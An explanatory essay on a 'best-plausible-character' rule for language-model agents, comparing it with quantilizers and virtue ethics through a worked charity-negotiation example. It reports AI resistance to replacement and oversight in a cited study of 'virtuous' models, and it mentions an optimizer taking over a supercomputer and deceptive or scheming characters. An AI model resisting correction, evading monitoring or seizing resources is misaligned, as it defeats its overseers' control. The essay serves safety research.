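# Choosing the best plausible character: a safety rule for agents built on language models

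## Language models as simulators, and the rule stated exactly

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies use these models to build agents, which are programs that write messages, run code and take other actions to pursue a goal someone has given them. A model learns from the text of a vast number of writers, so it can continue a document as very different people would, whether careful or reckless, honest or dishonest. Anyone who builds an agent on a model has to decide which of these characters the agent will act like. The best-plausible-character rule is one way to decide. An agent that follows it considers only the characters that the model gives a reasonable probability in the current situation, picks the best of them by some score, and acts as that character would. No published text appears to propose the rule in exactly this form.

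A safety researcher might want such a rule because an agent that maximizes an imperfect goal favours extreme actions, which are where the stated and intended goals are most likely to diverge. Imitating a typical person avoids this danger, but an agent that only imitates may be too weak to be useful.

### From predicting words to playing characters

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce new text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text (*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). The same loop can produce an entire letter or a month of negotiation.

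In training, the model runs over human-written text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to lower a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that seven letters in ten to a landlord begin with "Dear" and three with "Hello". A model that gives "Dear" the probability p and "Hello" the rest has an average penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, given enough representative data and training that runs to convergence, the model's probabilities approach those of the people who wrote the text. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

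Good prediction depends on clues about the writer. A letter that opens with a threat continues differently from one that opens with a reference number, and a model that uses such clues will have lower penalties. This leads to the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes it, a pretrained model (one trained only on prediction) is better understood as an engine for generating characters than as a single agent. One prompt may bring out a knowledgeable physician, another a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist. On this view, the model is the simulator, and each character is a pattern of traits, aims and habits that the model can imitate without having those aims itself.

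The view explains several otherwise odd results. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* acknowledges this, even though it doubts that a safety plan for superintelligent AI can rely on characters. In one example, further training on archaic bird names led a model to answer questions in Victorian prose. That is hard to explain if the model had merely learned some bird names. It makes sense if the training raised the probability of a character from the 1850s, who would also write in that style.

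"Persona" is another word for a character, but *Where is the Mind?* uses it more strictly, for a stable profile that one could recognize on another occasion. Many of the characters a model can play may not meet this definition. This matters for any rule that hands control to a character, because a villain's single line of dialogue may not determine how that villain would conduct a long negotiation.

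The simulator view may fit the models people actually use less well than it fits pretrained models, because companies put the former through post-training. According to the persona selection model that Anthropic has put forward, this stage refines one character among the many, the Assistant. Kang and colleagues measured a related effect in seven pretrained models and the instruction-tuned version of each, using five collections of dialogue that included Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and task-oriented conversations between people. They reasoned that a model which has learned the spread of human replies should give a real human reply about the same probability as one of its own. This was nearly true of the pretrained models, but the instruction-tuned models gave very high probability to their own replies and much less to human ones, so post-training had narrowed the range of replies.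 The models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the test concerns replies, not the characters behind them. Still, the direction of the result is clear enough to matter for a rule that selects among characters. Such a rule needs a wide range of them, so it has more to choose from in a pretrained model than in a finished assistant.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, raises a further doubt about treating models as simulators. In the discussion under *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one participant argues that reasoning models trained this way do something other than simulate a persona, so a naive theory of personas should not apply to them. Another replies that the training still strengthens human traits such as diligence, alongside new problem-solving skill. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* describes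 the same move away from simulation in terms of agency. A pure simulator does not act on the world and has no stable core, such as a fixed goal, that would make its behaviour predictable across situations. Post-training and software tools push models away from both conditions. The best-plausible-character rule adds agency more explicitly, through a separate procedure that chooses one of the simulator's characters and lets it act.

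### The output as a mixture

The simulator view has a compact mathematical form. Let x be the situation, which for a language model means all the text so far. Let c be a character and a an action, which may be a single message or a whole course of conduct. Then

P(a|x) = Σ P(c|x) P(a|c,x),

where the sum runs over all characters. In words: take the probability of each character in this situation, multiply it by the probability that this character would take the action, and add up the results. The left-hand side is the base distribution, the probabilities the model gives to actions before anyone selects anything.

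Kang and colleagues write the same formula as an integral over hidden states of the speaker, such as emotions, beliefs and goals, which the training data do not label. They also read it as a procedure for drawing a speaker and then drawing what that speaker would say. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, use it to separate "persona selection", the P(c|x) part, from "persona realization", the P(a|c,x) part. The formula is close to trivial as probability theory, since one can split any distribution this way over any hidden variable. The substantive claim is that a model's internal workings track something like characters. Zhang and colleagues call their version a functional decomposition, which does not require two separate modules inside the model.

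To illustrate the formula, suppose a charity lets an AI negotiate the price of medical supplies on its behalf. Given the charity's instructions and the letters so far, the model divides its probability among a few characters. A scorer, meaning whatever ranks the characters, has rated each by the results it would produce for the charity.

| Character | Probability | Score by results |
|---|---|---|
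| Careful clerk | 0.55 | 4 |
| Reformer | 0.30 | 6 |
| Expert negotiator | 0.10 | 7 |
| Ruthless schemer | 0.04 | 9 |
| All others together | 0.01 | below 4 |

One possible action is an opening message that threatens to walk away from the talks. Suppose the clerk would send it with probability 0.02, the reformer with 0.10, the negotiator with 0.30, the schemer with 0.60 and the others with 0.10. The formula gives 0.011 + 0.030 + 0.030 + 0.024 + 0.001 = 0.096, so plain imitation would open with the threat just under 10% of the time.

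The same numbers also give the probability that each character was the sender, given that the threat was sent. By Bayes' theorem, this is the character's term divided by the total. The schemer's term is 0.024 of the total 0.096, so seeing the threat raises the schemer's probability from 0.04 to 0.25. Each new message changes x and therefore changes the characters' weights.

### The rule in four steps

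The best-plausible-character rule uses the two parts of the mixture separately. It needs one number fixed in advance, the plausibility threshold τ (tau), which is the lowest probability a character can have and still be eligible.

1. Infer the characters: estimate P(c|x) for each of them.
2. Drop every character whose probability is below τ.
3. Score the characters that remain.
4. Act as the highest-scoring character would, by drawing an action from P(a|w,x), where w is the winner.

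With τ = 0.05, the rule excludes the schemer and the unnamed others, then picks the expert negotiator, who has the highest remaining score, 7. A maximizer, which skips the second step, picks the schemer. Plain imitation, which skips the second and third steps and draws a character at random, scores about 5.1 on average and plays the schemer in 4% of negotiations.

In the fourth step, the agent sends a message the expert negotiator would send, whether or not it is one of the negotiator's best. It does not search for the most profitable message the negotiator could conceivably send. The agent optimizes only when it chooses a character from a short list. The characters' probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/τ characters can pass the threshold, or twenty when τ is 0.05. The threshold also limits how much more likely the rule can make any action than it was under the base distribution.

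The four steps don't set τ, and the outcome depends heavily on it. In the charity's case, if τ is 0.04 or below, the schemer is eligible and the rule makes the same choice as the maximizer. The rule selects the negotiator if τ is above 0.04 and up to 0.10, the reformer if it is above 0.10 and up to 0.30, and the clerk if it is above 0.30 and up to 0.55. Above 0.55 no character is eligible, and the rule needs a fallback, such as handing the decision back to a person. At τ = 0.05, the schemer is excluded by only one percentage point in the model's estimate.

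The rule's choice also depends on how the characters are grouped. Kang and colleagues' integral runs over a continuum of speaker states, where no single state has a positive probability, so a threshold makes sense only after someone has sorted the states into groups. If the expert negotiator is split into three kinds, with probabilities 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, all three fail the test and the reformer wins. Merging the negotiator and the schemer into "hard bargainers" instead produces a group that passes at 0.14 and wins with an average score of about 7.6. An agent that acts as a typical member of that group will play the schemer two times in seven. A full statement of the rule therefore includes a list of characters or a method for drawing one up.

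### What the score measures, and how it can mislead

The scores in the example are utilities, numbers that stand for how good an outcome is by some standard. An expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Zhang and colleagues define the expected utility needed to score a persona by its results. They assign a utility to each complete course of action on a task, then average over the courses of action the persona might take. The schemer's 9 is such an average, high even though some of its bluffs fail.

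An agent that would pick the schemer for that reason is consequentialist, meaning that it chooses whatever it expects to bring about the best outcome, with no independent limit on means. Choosing the 9 over the 7 would be fine if the score captured everything the charity cared about, but the schemer does well partly because of what the score omits. A score that counts money saved by year's end, for instance, leaves out the lies told to save it and the suppliers who will never deal with the charity again.

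This is a case of Goodhart's law, according to which selecting hard on an imperfect measure weakens its link to what it was meant to measure. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of a person told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible within a year, who will do reasonable things towards that end. An optimizing AI given the same task might work out that it could calculate many more digits by taking over another supercomputer, and the plan looks attractive because only digits count. Kang and colleagues cite milder evidence from existing systems, in work on simulated users. An automated judge was supposed to measure likeness to humans, but training a model for a high score from it lowered the probability that the model gave to what real people had said.

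The rule limits the characters the agent can choose from, but it does not correct faults in the score used to choose among them. It relies on the assumption that a character common enough to pass the threshold is less likely to be one of the extreme cases. Whether that assumption holds depends on the model and the situation. A model might well give ruthless schemers a probability of 0.30 when the text is a thriller or the records of a dishonest firm.

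### The nearest relatives in print

The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes closest. It considers building a quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, by sampling many answers from a language model and keeping the best. A single sample from a model prompted to write as a good person is about as safe as such a person and no more powerful, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Taking many samples improves the results, but the search also reaches stranger characters, such as a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good human biologist. The essay suggests in passing that one might get the intended agent by asking only for agents that are "generally plausible in the training distribution", a suggestion that the threshold τ turns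 into a procedure.

The essay also raises a concern that τ does not address, which is that capable people are more dangerous than ordinary ones even when they are perfectly plausible. For example, a gifted biologist may in good faith invent something that makes engineered pandemics easier.

Kang and colleagues built a working system with a similar division of labour, though their aim was realistic dialogue rather than safety. In their "tandem" models, a pretrained model proposes several replies and an instruction-tuned model selects one without rewriting it. The system selects replies instead of characters, and it limits the options by sampling, which is a looser filter than the rule's threshold. If the charity's agent drew eight characters at random from the mixture and kept the best, the schemer would be among the eight about 28 per cent of the time, and the agent would choose it whenever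 it was. The threshold reduces that figure to zero, provided the model has the probabilities right.

Zhang and colleagues aim for performance on tasks. They define the ideal policy as the one with the highest expected utility and set no minimum probability for a persona. This policy selects the best persona for the task and then realizes it in the best feasible way. In the charity example, it would select the schemer and make it scheme as well as possible. The best-plausible-character rule restrains both steps. The threshold limits which characters can be chosen, and the chosen character's conduct is left as the model predicts it.

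### Once or at every step, by results or by traits

The four steps do not specify how often the agent should go through them. It can choose a character once, at the start of the talks, and let the negotiator handle everything until there is a deal, or it can choose again before each message.

The difference is larger than it looks, because the agent's own messages become part of the situation. Suppose the negotiator is chosen first and opens with the threat to walk away. If the agent then recalculates the characters' probabilities from the correspondence, the schemer's probability is 0.25, as calculated above. That makes the schemer eligible, and because it has the highest score, it writes the next message. The agent would still be acting as the negotiator if it had chosen only once, or if it chose at every step using the probabilities from the start of the talks and the scores stayed the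 same. A complete statement of the rule therefore has to specify whether the agent's own conduct counts as evidence about which characters are plausible.

An agent that chooses its character once must then keep that character fixed, which is difficult because a short description fits many different people. "Expert negotiator", for example, includes some people who bluff. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same few traits may therefore produce speakers who contradict each other, even though the model has made no error. As remedies, they discuss adding each newly revealed trait to the text that the model sees, or beginning with a life story detailed enough to come close to singling out one individual. They also observe that pretrained models can lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long conversation, so an agent may need later reminders of the character it chose.

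The other variation is to have the charity's scorer rank characters by traits, such as honesty, fairness or patience, instead of by results. A scorer that put honesty above all else would place the schemer last whatever the value of τ, and might well prefer the clerk to the negotiator. *Aligning to Virtues* argues more generally for giving AI systems virtues like integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness rather than consequentialist values. It argues that an AI with consequentialist values has an incentive to acquire power in order to pursue them, which brings it into conflict with everyone who does not share those values or does not trust the AI. The essay acknowledges that virtues leave more to the system's judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. One reader objects that people who agree on the names of the virtues disagree enormously about how to apply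 them. Anyone designing a trait scorer for the charity would face that problem immediately, because they would have to decide whether an honest negotiator may keep quiet about the highest price the charity would pay.

Traits are also harder to observe than results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel and choose in characteristic ways, rather than just a habit of doing the right thing. Someone who deals honestly only because it is the best policy, or for fear of being caught, does not have the virtue of honesty. A sample of a character's letters is therefore not enough to score its traits, because a schemer who had so far found it convenient to tell the truth would have written much the same letters.

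## The case for choosing the best plausible character

If a schemer can fool the scorer by behaving well, the scorer will sometimes pick the wrong character. The rule's most definite merit is that it limits how bad such a mistake can be, however bad the scorer is. The other arguments for the rule are less exact. Choosing a whole character brings in its scruples along with its skill, which choosing actions separately may not do, and some moral philosophers have defended a similar rule for people.

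### A limit on the harm

The proof needs only the mixture formula. Let w be the character that wins. The base probability of an action a is a sum over all characters in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as the winner's own term:

P(a|x) ≥ P(w|x) P(a|w,x).

Divide both sides by P(w|x):

P(a|w,x) ≤ P(a|x) / P(w|x).

The left-hand side is now the probability that the agent takes action a once the rule has chosen w. Because w passed the threshold, P(w|x) is at least τ, and so

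P(a|w,x) ≤ P(a|x) / τ.

Choosing a character therefore makes no action more than 1/τ times as likely as it was under plain imitation. To turn this into a statement about harm, let h(a) be the harm that one should expect from action a, with zero for a harmless action. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a|w,x) h(a) ≤ (1/τ) Σ P(a|x) h(a).

The expected harm from following the rule is at most 1/τ times the expected harm from imitation.

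In the charity's negotiation, the expert negotiator has a probability of 0.10, so choosing it makes any action at most 10 times as likely as under imitation. Before the character is chosen, the charity knows only that its probability will meet the threshold of 0.05, so the limit is 20 times. Most actions stay well below these limits. The probability of threatening to walk away rises from 0.096 under imitation to 0.30 under the negotiator, roughly a threefold increase, because other characters would sometimes make the threat too. Only an action unique to the negotiator becomes 10 times as likely. If imitation carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of bankrupting a supplier, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 with the negotiator and at most 1 in 500 with any eligible character.

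The derivation of the bound doesn't involve the scorer, so the bound holds even if the scorer is inaccurate or a supplier has paid someone to rig it. A maximizer offers no comparable assurance, because it may choose a message that the model gave a one-in-a-billion probability and send it with certainty.

The threshold also limits how many candidates the scorer compares, to at most twenty when τ is 0.05 and to three in the charity's case. This weakens the effect of Goodhart's law, because a search over many candidates tends to find the ones that the scorer overrates most. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the largest of twenty errors averages about 1.9 standard deviations and the largest of a million about 4.9. The gap is far wider if extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve.

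The bound holds only if harm is never negative. Suppose there are two characters, each with a probability of 0.5, and one would save a supplier £1,000 while the other would cost it £1,000. If gains cancel losses, imitation does zero harm on average, so the bound, which is a multiple of that average, is also zero. Yet the rule may well pick the character that costs the supplier £1,000. The charity must therefore leave benefits out of h.

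The estimate of harm must also reflect the circumstances in which the agent will work. *Aligning to Virtues* points out that an action that is fine for one AI might be very harmful if a million AIs do it. A supplier can survive one charity's threat to walk away, but perhaps not the same threat from every charity that uses the same agent. An estimate that considers each negotiation separately will miss this.

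A multiple of the base risk is reassuring only when the base risk is small. With τ at 0.05, a 5% chance of disaster under imitation raises the limit to 100%, which provides no protection. The action a also has to stand for the agent's conduct over the whole task, with one character throughout. If the agent chooses a character again before every message, the factor applies each time, and the limit soon reaches 100% in a long conversation.

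A drawback of the bound is that it limits good actions as much as bad ones. If an agent that only imitates would strike a brilliant bargain in one negotiation in a thousand, an agent that uses the best plausible character will strike it in at most one in fifty. A quantilizer offers a matching guarantee, with q in place of τ, while selecting actions directly, so anyone who prefers to select characters needs a further reason.

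### Skill that comes with scruples

Suppose the charity's agent instead chose message by message, each time sending the most profitable message that some fairly ordinary negotiator might send. It would bluff about a rival offer in one message, as many people occasionally do, and feign impatience in the next. Each message is plausible on its own, but together they are the work of someone who bluffs at every opportunity, and the model may give such a person almost no probability. The expert negotiator might open with a threat three times in ten, but may also keep promises and remember that the charity will need the same supplier next year. An agent that draws all its conduct from this one character adopts the promise-keeping and foresight along with the threats.

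The philosophical account of virtue gives some reason to expect such connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person prefers honest colleagues and friends, isn't amused by certain stories of trickery, and is distressed when people close to her act dishonestly. If a model has learned these patterns from text, an agent that plays an honest negotiator will have many scruples nobody listed. The same entry also gives reasons to expect gaps in these connections. People who are usually kind can be less kind to strangers with the wrong accent, and courage lets a desperado do worse things than a timid criminal could.

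Some experimental evidence suggests that models learn traits in bundles. Researchers had already found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a narrow set of good examples can make a model behave well in general. They took Mistral 7B, a small model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training, and trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had rewritten the responses in the second half to fit one of four constitutions (written sets of principles), based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or subordination to humans.

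All the narrowly trained models became safer on a broad benchmark, and also in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training examples. A general habit of refusing could explain these gains, but it explains less well why the models also came to endorse the ethical outlook of their own constitutions. The model trained on consequentialist answers, for instance, agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty. Some outlooks carried over better than others, so models may learn some characters as more tightly connected sets of traits than others. The experiment involved training, whereas the rule uses a model without further training, but both depend on the premise that once a model takes on part of a character, it tends to take on the rest.

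*Aligning to Virtues*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives reasons to want more than rules. A careful speaker can mislead without breaking a rule against lying, but someone who has absorbed the virtue of honesty takes care to be understood correctly. In the charity's negotiations, a filter that deleted false sentences would pass "other suppliers have contacted us" even if the only contact had been an advertising leaflet, but an honest negotiator would not write it.

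Ngo also expects virtues to withstand pressure. A consequentialist can reason themselves into a white lie far more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty, so an AI that starts out virtuous should more easily keep its values when people try to train it to cause harm. Honesty also lets groups of agents trust one another, and gives each of them an incentive to stay honest. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* suggests that to care about honesty is "to promote honesty honestly", which would make honesty a value that endorses itself.

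Some of this does not apply to the rule, because Ngo is writing about values that an AI holds, while an agent under the rule only adopts a character for a task. The negotiator character may resist a supplier's pressure to lie, but it has no defence against a change in the scorer, which would replace it with a different character.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One asked whether anybody would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was unshakeably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, when people care about whether planes crash. Another replied that a cold calculator aiming to prevent crashes would destroy all planes and everyone able to build them. Both are caricatures, and the first overlooks what philosophers usually mean by virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtuous people are mindful of consequences, and full virtue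 requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how to bring about the good one intends. Well-meaning children lack practical wisdom and often harm the people they want to help.

The critic who raised the aviation example also expected a virtuous AI to lose to a consequentialist one that was willing to do whatever it took. The rule does have this disadvantage. The expert negotiator scores 7 and the schemer 9, so a charity that uses the negotiator will do noticeably worse when it has to compete with schemers for scarce supplies.

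A different reader doubted that virtues make the technical problem any easier. Someone who could make an AI follow virtues robustly, in the way people intend, could probably make it value humanity directly, without virtues as a stand-in. The rule answers this objection better than Ngo's proposal does, because it picks a character the model can already imitate instead of installing anything. But the imitation must stay accurate in situations unlike any in the training text, which is a large part of the difficulty the reader had in mind. The same reader warned that virtues are easy to reframe, so that aggression against someone who has broken his word passes for justice. For example, a principled negotiator who concludes that the supplier has bargained in bad faith may feel entitled to bluff.

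Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) report more troubling evidence in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They trained models on one of three constitutions, which described a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent or a generic helpful and harmless agent. On a standard test of harmful requests, the virtuous models were as safe as the generic ones and safer than the subordinate ones. But on a 779-item questionnaire about topics such as acquiring power and escaping human monitoring, the virtuous models gave more answers that would be alarming from a very powerful AI. The researchers also tested the models in 240 simulated workplace scenarios, in which a model read in its inbox that the organization planned, for example, to replace it or to require approval for its actions. The virtuous models acted against such decisions significantly more often than the subordinate ones.

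Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The virtuous constitution emphasised autonomy, dignity and a sense of self-worth, as Aristotle did, which is close to an instruction to resist interference. The workplace score also counts requests for reconsideration as well as blackmail. A character chosen for dutifulness, which is on Ngo's list of virtues, might behave differently. Even so, Del Pinal and colleagues consider their findings relevant to instructions that sound as safe as "Act like a wise or virtuous person would", and the rule with a trait scorer is nearly that instruction. If the charity decided halfway through the talks to take over from its agent, a negotiator with strong principles might object. Choosing a subordinate character would not solve the problem, because the subordinate models complied most readily with harmful requests.

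### What a virtuous person would do

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether "do what a virtuous person would do" is good guidance. Virtue ethics starts from character instead of duties or consequences, and critics have pressed its defenders to explain which actions are right. Rosalind Hursthouse gave the most influential answer. On her account, as Kawall (2014) explains in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, right actions are those that a virtuous person, acting in character, would take in the same situation. "Acting in character" excludes what such a person might do when drugged or exhausted. Hursthouse makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, such as when a parent can save only one of her children. In these cases, the decision can be right even though the action is too terrible to be called right.

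The best-plausible-character rule also chooses a good agent first and derives the action from that agent. But the best character available may fall well short of virtue. The rule also samples from everything that character might do, including lapses, so an agent playing the careful clerk will still open with a threat two times in a hundred.

Virtue ethicists' reason for judging actions by what a virtuous person would do also applies to this rule. Moral theorists once commonly hoped for a code of universal rules that even a person without virtue could apply correctly. But in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more and more of them agreed on the general rules and still took opposite sides on practical controversies. Many came to accept that applying rules takes judgement informed by experience. If so, no list of permitted messages will be enough for the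 charity's agent. It needs a source of judgement, and a well-chosen character might be one.

Some standard objections to Hursthouse's account matter less for designing an agent than they do in philosophy. One is that ordinary people can't tell what a virtuous person would do. Hursthouse answers that they can often ask a virtuous person, and that everybody knows honest people don't readily deceive. A language model offers another way to find out, because it is trained to predict what various kinds of people would write. Another objection is that saving a drowning person is right because it saves a life, not because virtuous people would do it. This is a problem for a theory of what makes actions right, but an agent's designer needs only a reliable guide to which actions are good.

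Robert Johnson's objection, from *Virtue and Right* (2003), is harder to set aside because it challenges whether the guide is reliable. Johnson imagines a habitual liar who wants to reform and keeps a written record of her lies. She seems to be acting rightly, yet a fully virtuous person would never keep such a record because she would have no lies to write down. In *Virtues for the Imperfect* (2018), Nieswandt and Hlobil restate the objection as a short argument. Some actions are right for an imperfect agent even though a fully virtuous agent would not perform them under any circumstances. If Hursthouse's account were true, a fully virtuous agent would perform every right action under some circumstances. The account is therefore false.

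Imitating a virtuous person can also go wrong. A virtuous player who has lost a match walks over to congratulate the winner, but a player who would start a fight if they got that close should smile and leave.

One reply is to change what "right" means. Russell (2008), in *That “Ought” Does Not Imply “Right”*, argues that virtue ethicists do not assume that whatever a person ought to do is right. They can reserve "right" for excellent actions and still hold that the liar ought to keep her record. Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, answers with the case of Henri, a petty criminal who risks his life to free a family that his gang has kidnapped. No virtuous person would be in Henri's position, but his act is surely more admirable than a virtuous person's declining too large a slice of cake. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, makes the more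 practical objection that Russell's distinction still leaves the liar without advice. This is the objection that matters for an AI agent, because the charity wants to know what its agent should send, whether or not the message counts as "right".

### Imitating someone better informed

An agent that follows the rule is always in something like the liar's position, because it is never the person it imitates. An expert negotiator remembers earlier dealings with the supplier and can telephone colleagues, while the agent may have only the letters in front of it. Imitating an honest character can therefore produce a dishonest letter. A real negotiator might truthfully write "as we agreed last spring", and a model that imitates negotiators may well write the same phrase when there was no such agreement.

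A similar problem affects competence. After twenty years in the job, a negotiator may close a deal without rechecking every figure. An agent imitating that expert will tend to leave out precautions the expert no longer needs, but an agent that can lose track of earlier terms should recheck every figure. Its equivalent of the liar's record would be a running list of offers and a habit of asking the charity before it commits to anything.

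The remaining replies to Johnson can serve as proposed repairs to the rule. Tiberius (2006), in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, defines right action by the virtuous person's reasons rather than her actions. The liar is then right to keep her record, because she does so for the sake of honesty. An agent built on this idea would adopt the negotiator's reasons, such as keeping the supplier's trust, and find its own way to act on them.

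But McAleer (2010) objects in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* that reasons broad enough for a virtuous person and a flawed one to share may justify almost anything. The example is the television serial killer Dexter, who shares a commitment to justice and a safer city with his step-sister, a police detective. Van Zyl describes a drug addict who has promised to marry two women. A virtuous person's reasons, such as keeping promises, point towards marrying one of them, but he should marry nobody until he has overcome the addiction. An AI agent would also need some procedure to search for actions that serve the reasons, but the 1/τ bound covers only actions drawn from the character itself.

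Van Zyl and McAleer both suggest that people who cannot act as the virtuous do can at least avoid acting as the vicious do. A vicious person would make no effort to improve, so the liar should make one. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that nobody could be completely vicious, because one cannot be both cowardly and rash about the same thing, and that partly vicious people often do what is right. The charity could still use the idea as a filter. The agent would discard any draft typical of the schemer and draw another from the negotiator. This loosens the bound. If the filter rejects half of the negotiator's drafts, each remaining draft becomes twice as likely, and the limit rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20.

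Kawall's own solution, in the 2014 chapter, is to consult virtuous observers instead of virtuous agents. An action is permissible if at least one unimpaired, fully informed, virtuous observer would judge it permissible. Such an observer can approve of the liar keeping a record even though the observer doesn't need one. In the charity's case, the negotiator would review the agent's drafts instead of writing them and could advise a forgetful program to recheck its figures.

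"Fully informed" is the hard condition to meet. Kawall includes it because of cases like the conscientious doctor who gives a hundred villagers the best available treatment and permanently harms them, since they all have an allergy nobody knew about. A simulated observer has only the information the model can supply, so it would have approved the treatment.

The reply that Nieswandt and Hlobil prefer fits the rule best. They argue that fully virtuous people have dispositions that they never show, including dispositions about what to do if they stop being fully virtuous. On this view, the right action is what a person who is actually virtuous would do if they were in the situation and had whatever faults it involves. For example, a virtuous person who became unable to resist the Sirens would, like Ulysses, ask to be tied to the mast.

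For the charity's agent, this means changing the situation x but keeping the four-step procedure. The text the model sees could describe a negotiator who has no memory of earlier deals, cannot telephone anyone and must work from the file alone. A sensible expert in that position would check the figures and ask before signing. The model could predict this from what people have written about newcomers, temporary replacements and patients with memory loss. The bound would then apply to the new situation.

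However, changing the text would also change the model's probabilities. As the text more accurately describes the agent as a program that has never met a supplier, it becomes less like the letters of expert negotiators, and probability may shift to other characters. If the expert negotiator's probability falls below 0.05, the charity may have to settle for the reformer.

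## The case for limiting the search over actions: quantilizers and other mild optimizers

The quantilizer's matching limit, 1/q, comes from Jessica Taylor, who published the design in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She also proved that no other design within the limit has a higher expected score. The quantilizer is the best-known form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Taylor's theorem implies that having an agent choose among characters instead usually lowers the expected score, so anyone who proposes this has to explain its benefit.

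The reasons for limiting the search still apply. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model an agent whose training guarantees that its values pass some test of agreement with human values. They identify conditions under which an agent can pass the test and still push expected human value below a catastrophic level once it has enough power to optimize the world. They therefore argue against relying on training alone, and give quantilizers as an example of a design that limits optimization.

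### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a way to estimate each action's utility, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions from highest to lowest expected utility and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the best action that has any base probability.

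MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that must make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer might choose a strategy that causes one. If the base distribution reflects how likely people are to make each trade, a 0.1-quantilizer picks a trade at random from the best tenth of human trading, weighted by how common each one is.

The bound follows in one line. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides what remains by q so that the probabilities add up to one. Therefore

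Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

and, as with the character rule, it follows that expected harm is at most 1/q times what imitation would cause. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times as harmful as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, whereas an agent that optimizes as hard as it can may end up choosing only among bad ones.

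Taylor's optimality theorem assumes a designer who requires that the agent's expected harm never exceed 1/q times that of imitation, but who has no idea which actions are harmful. The requirement must hold even if all the harm comes from a single action a, in which case it reduces to P(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where P(a) is the agent's probability of taking that action and D(a) is its probability under imitation. Since any action might be the harmful one, this limit applies to every action. The agent that maximizes expected utility within these limits is a quantilizer. It gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the second best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one.

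A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because keeping an agent close to a safe policy is already a common idea in AI training. The theorem applies when someone can specify a safe policy but knows only that the costs of departing from it are never negative.

### What the character rule gives up

Let p be the probability of the character the threshold rule selects. By the bound in the previous section, the rule has the same ceilings as a quantilizer with q = p. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, this quantilizer scores at least as well on average, provided the two agents use the same scorer and the quantilizer chooses among whole courses of conduct. The argument also works for a quantilizer that draws characters instead of actions. The rule therefore cannot have higher expected utility than a quantilizer with the same bound,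 and any advantage it has must come from something the scorer doesn't measure.

In the charity's negotiation, the winner is the expert negotiator, with p = 0.10. A quantilizer over characters with q = 0.1 samples from the top 0.1 of probability, which consists of the schemer's entire 0.04 and 0.06 from the negotiator. It plays the schemer 40% of the time and scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.8 on average. An agent that draws ten characters at random and keeps the best is subject to the same tenfold limit, because each draw produces a given character with only its base probability.

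| Method | Limit on any action's increase | Average score | Plays the schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | no increase | 5.1 | 4% |
| Threshold rule, τ = 0.05 | 10 times | 7.0 | never |
| Best of ten draws | 10 times | 7.4 | 34% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 7.8 | 40% |

The quantilizer scores 0.8 points more than the threshold rule, but it plays the schemer in two negotiations out of five. If the schemer does damage that the score ignores, such as lying to suppliers, the quantilizer loses its advantage once that damage is worth 2 points in each of those negotiations.

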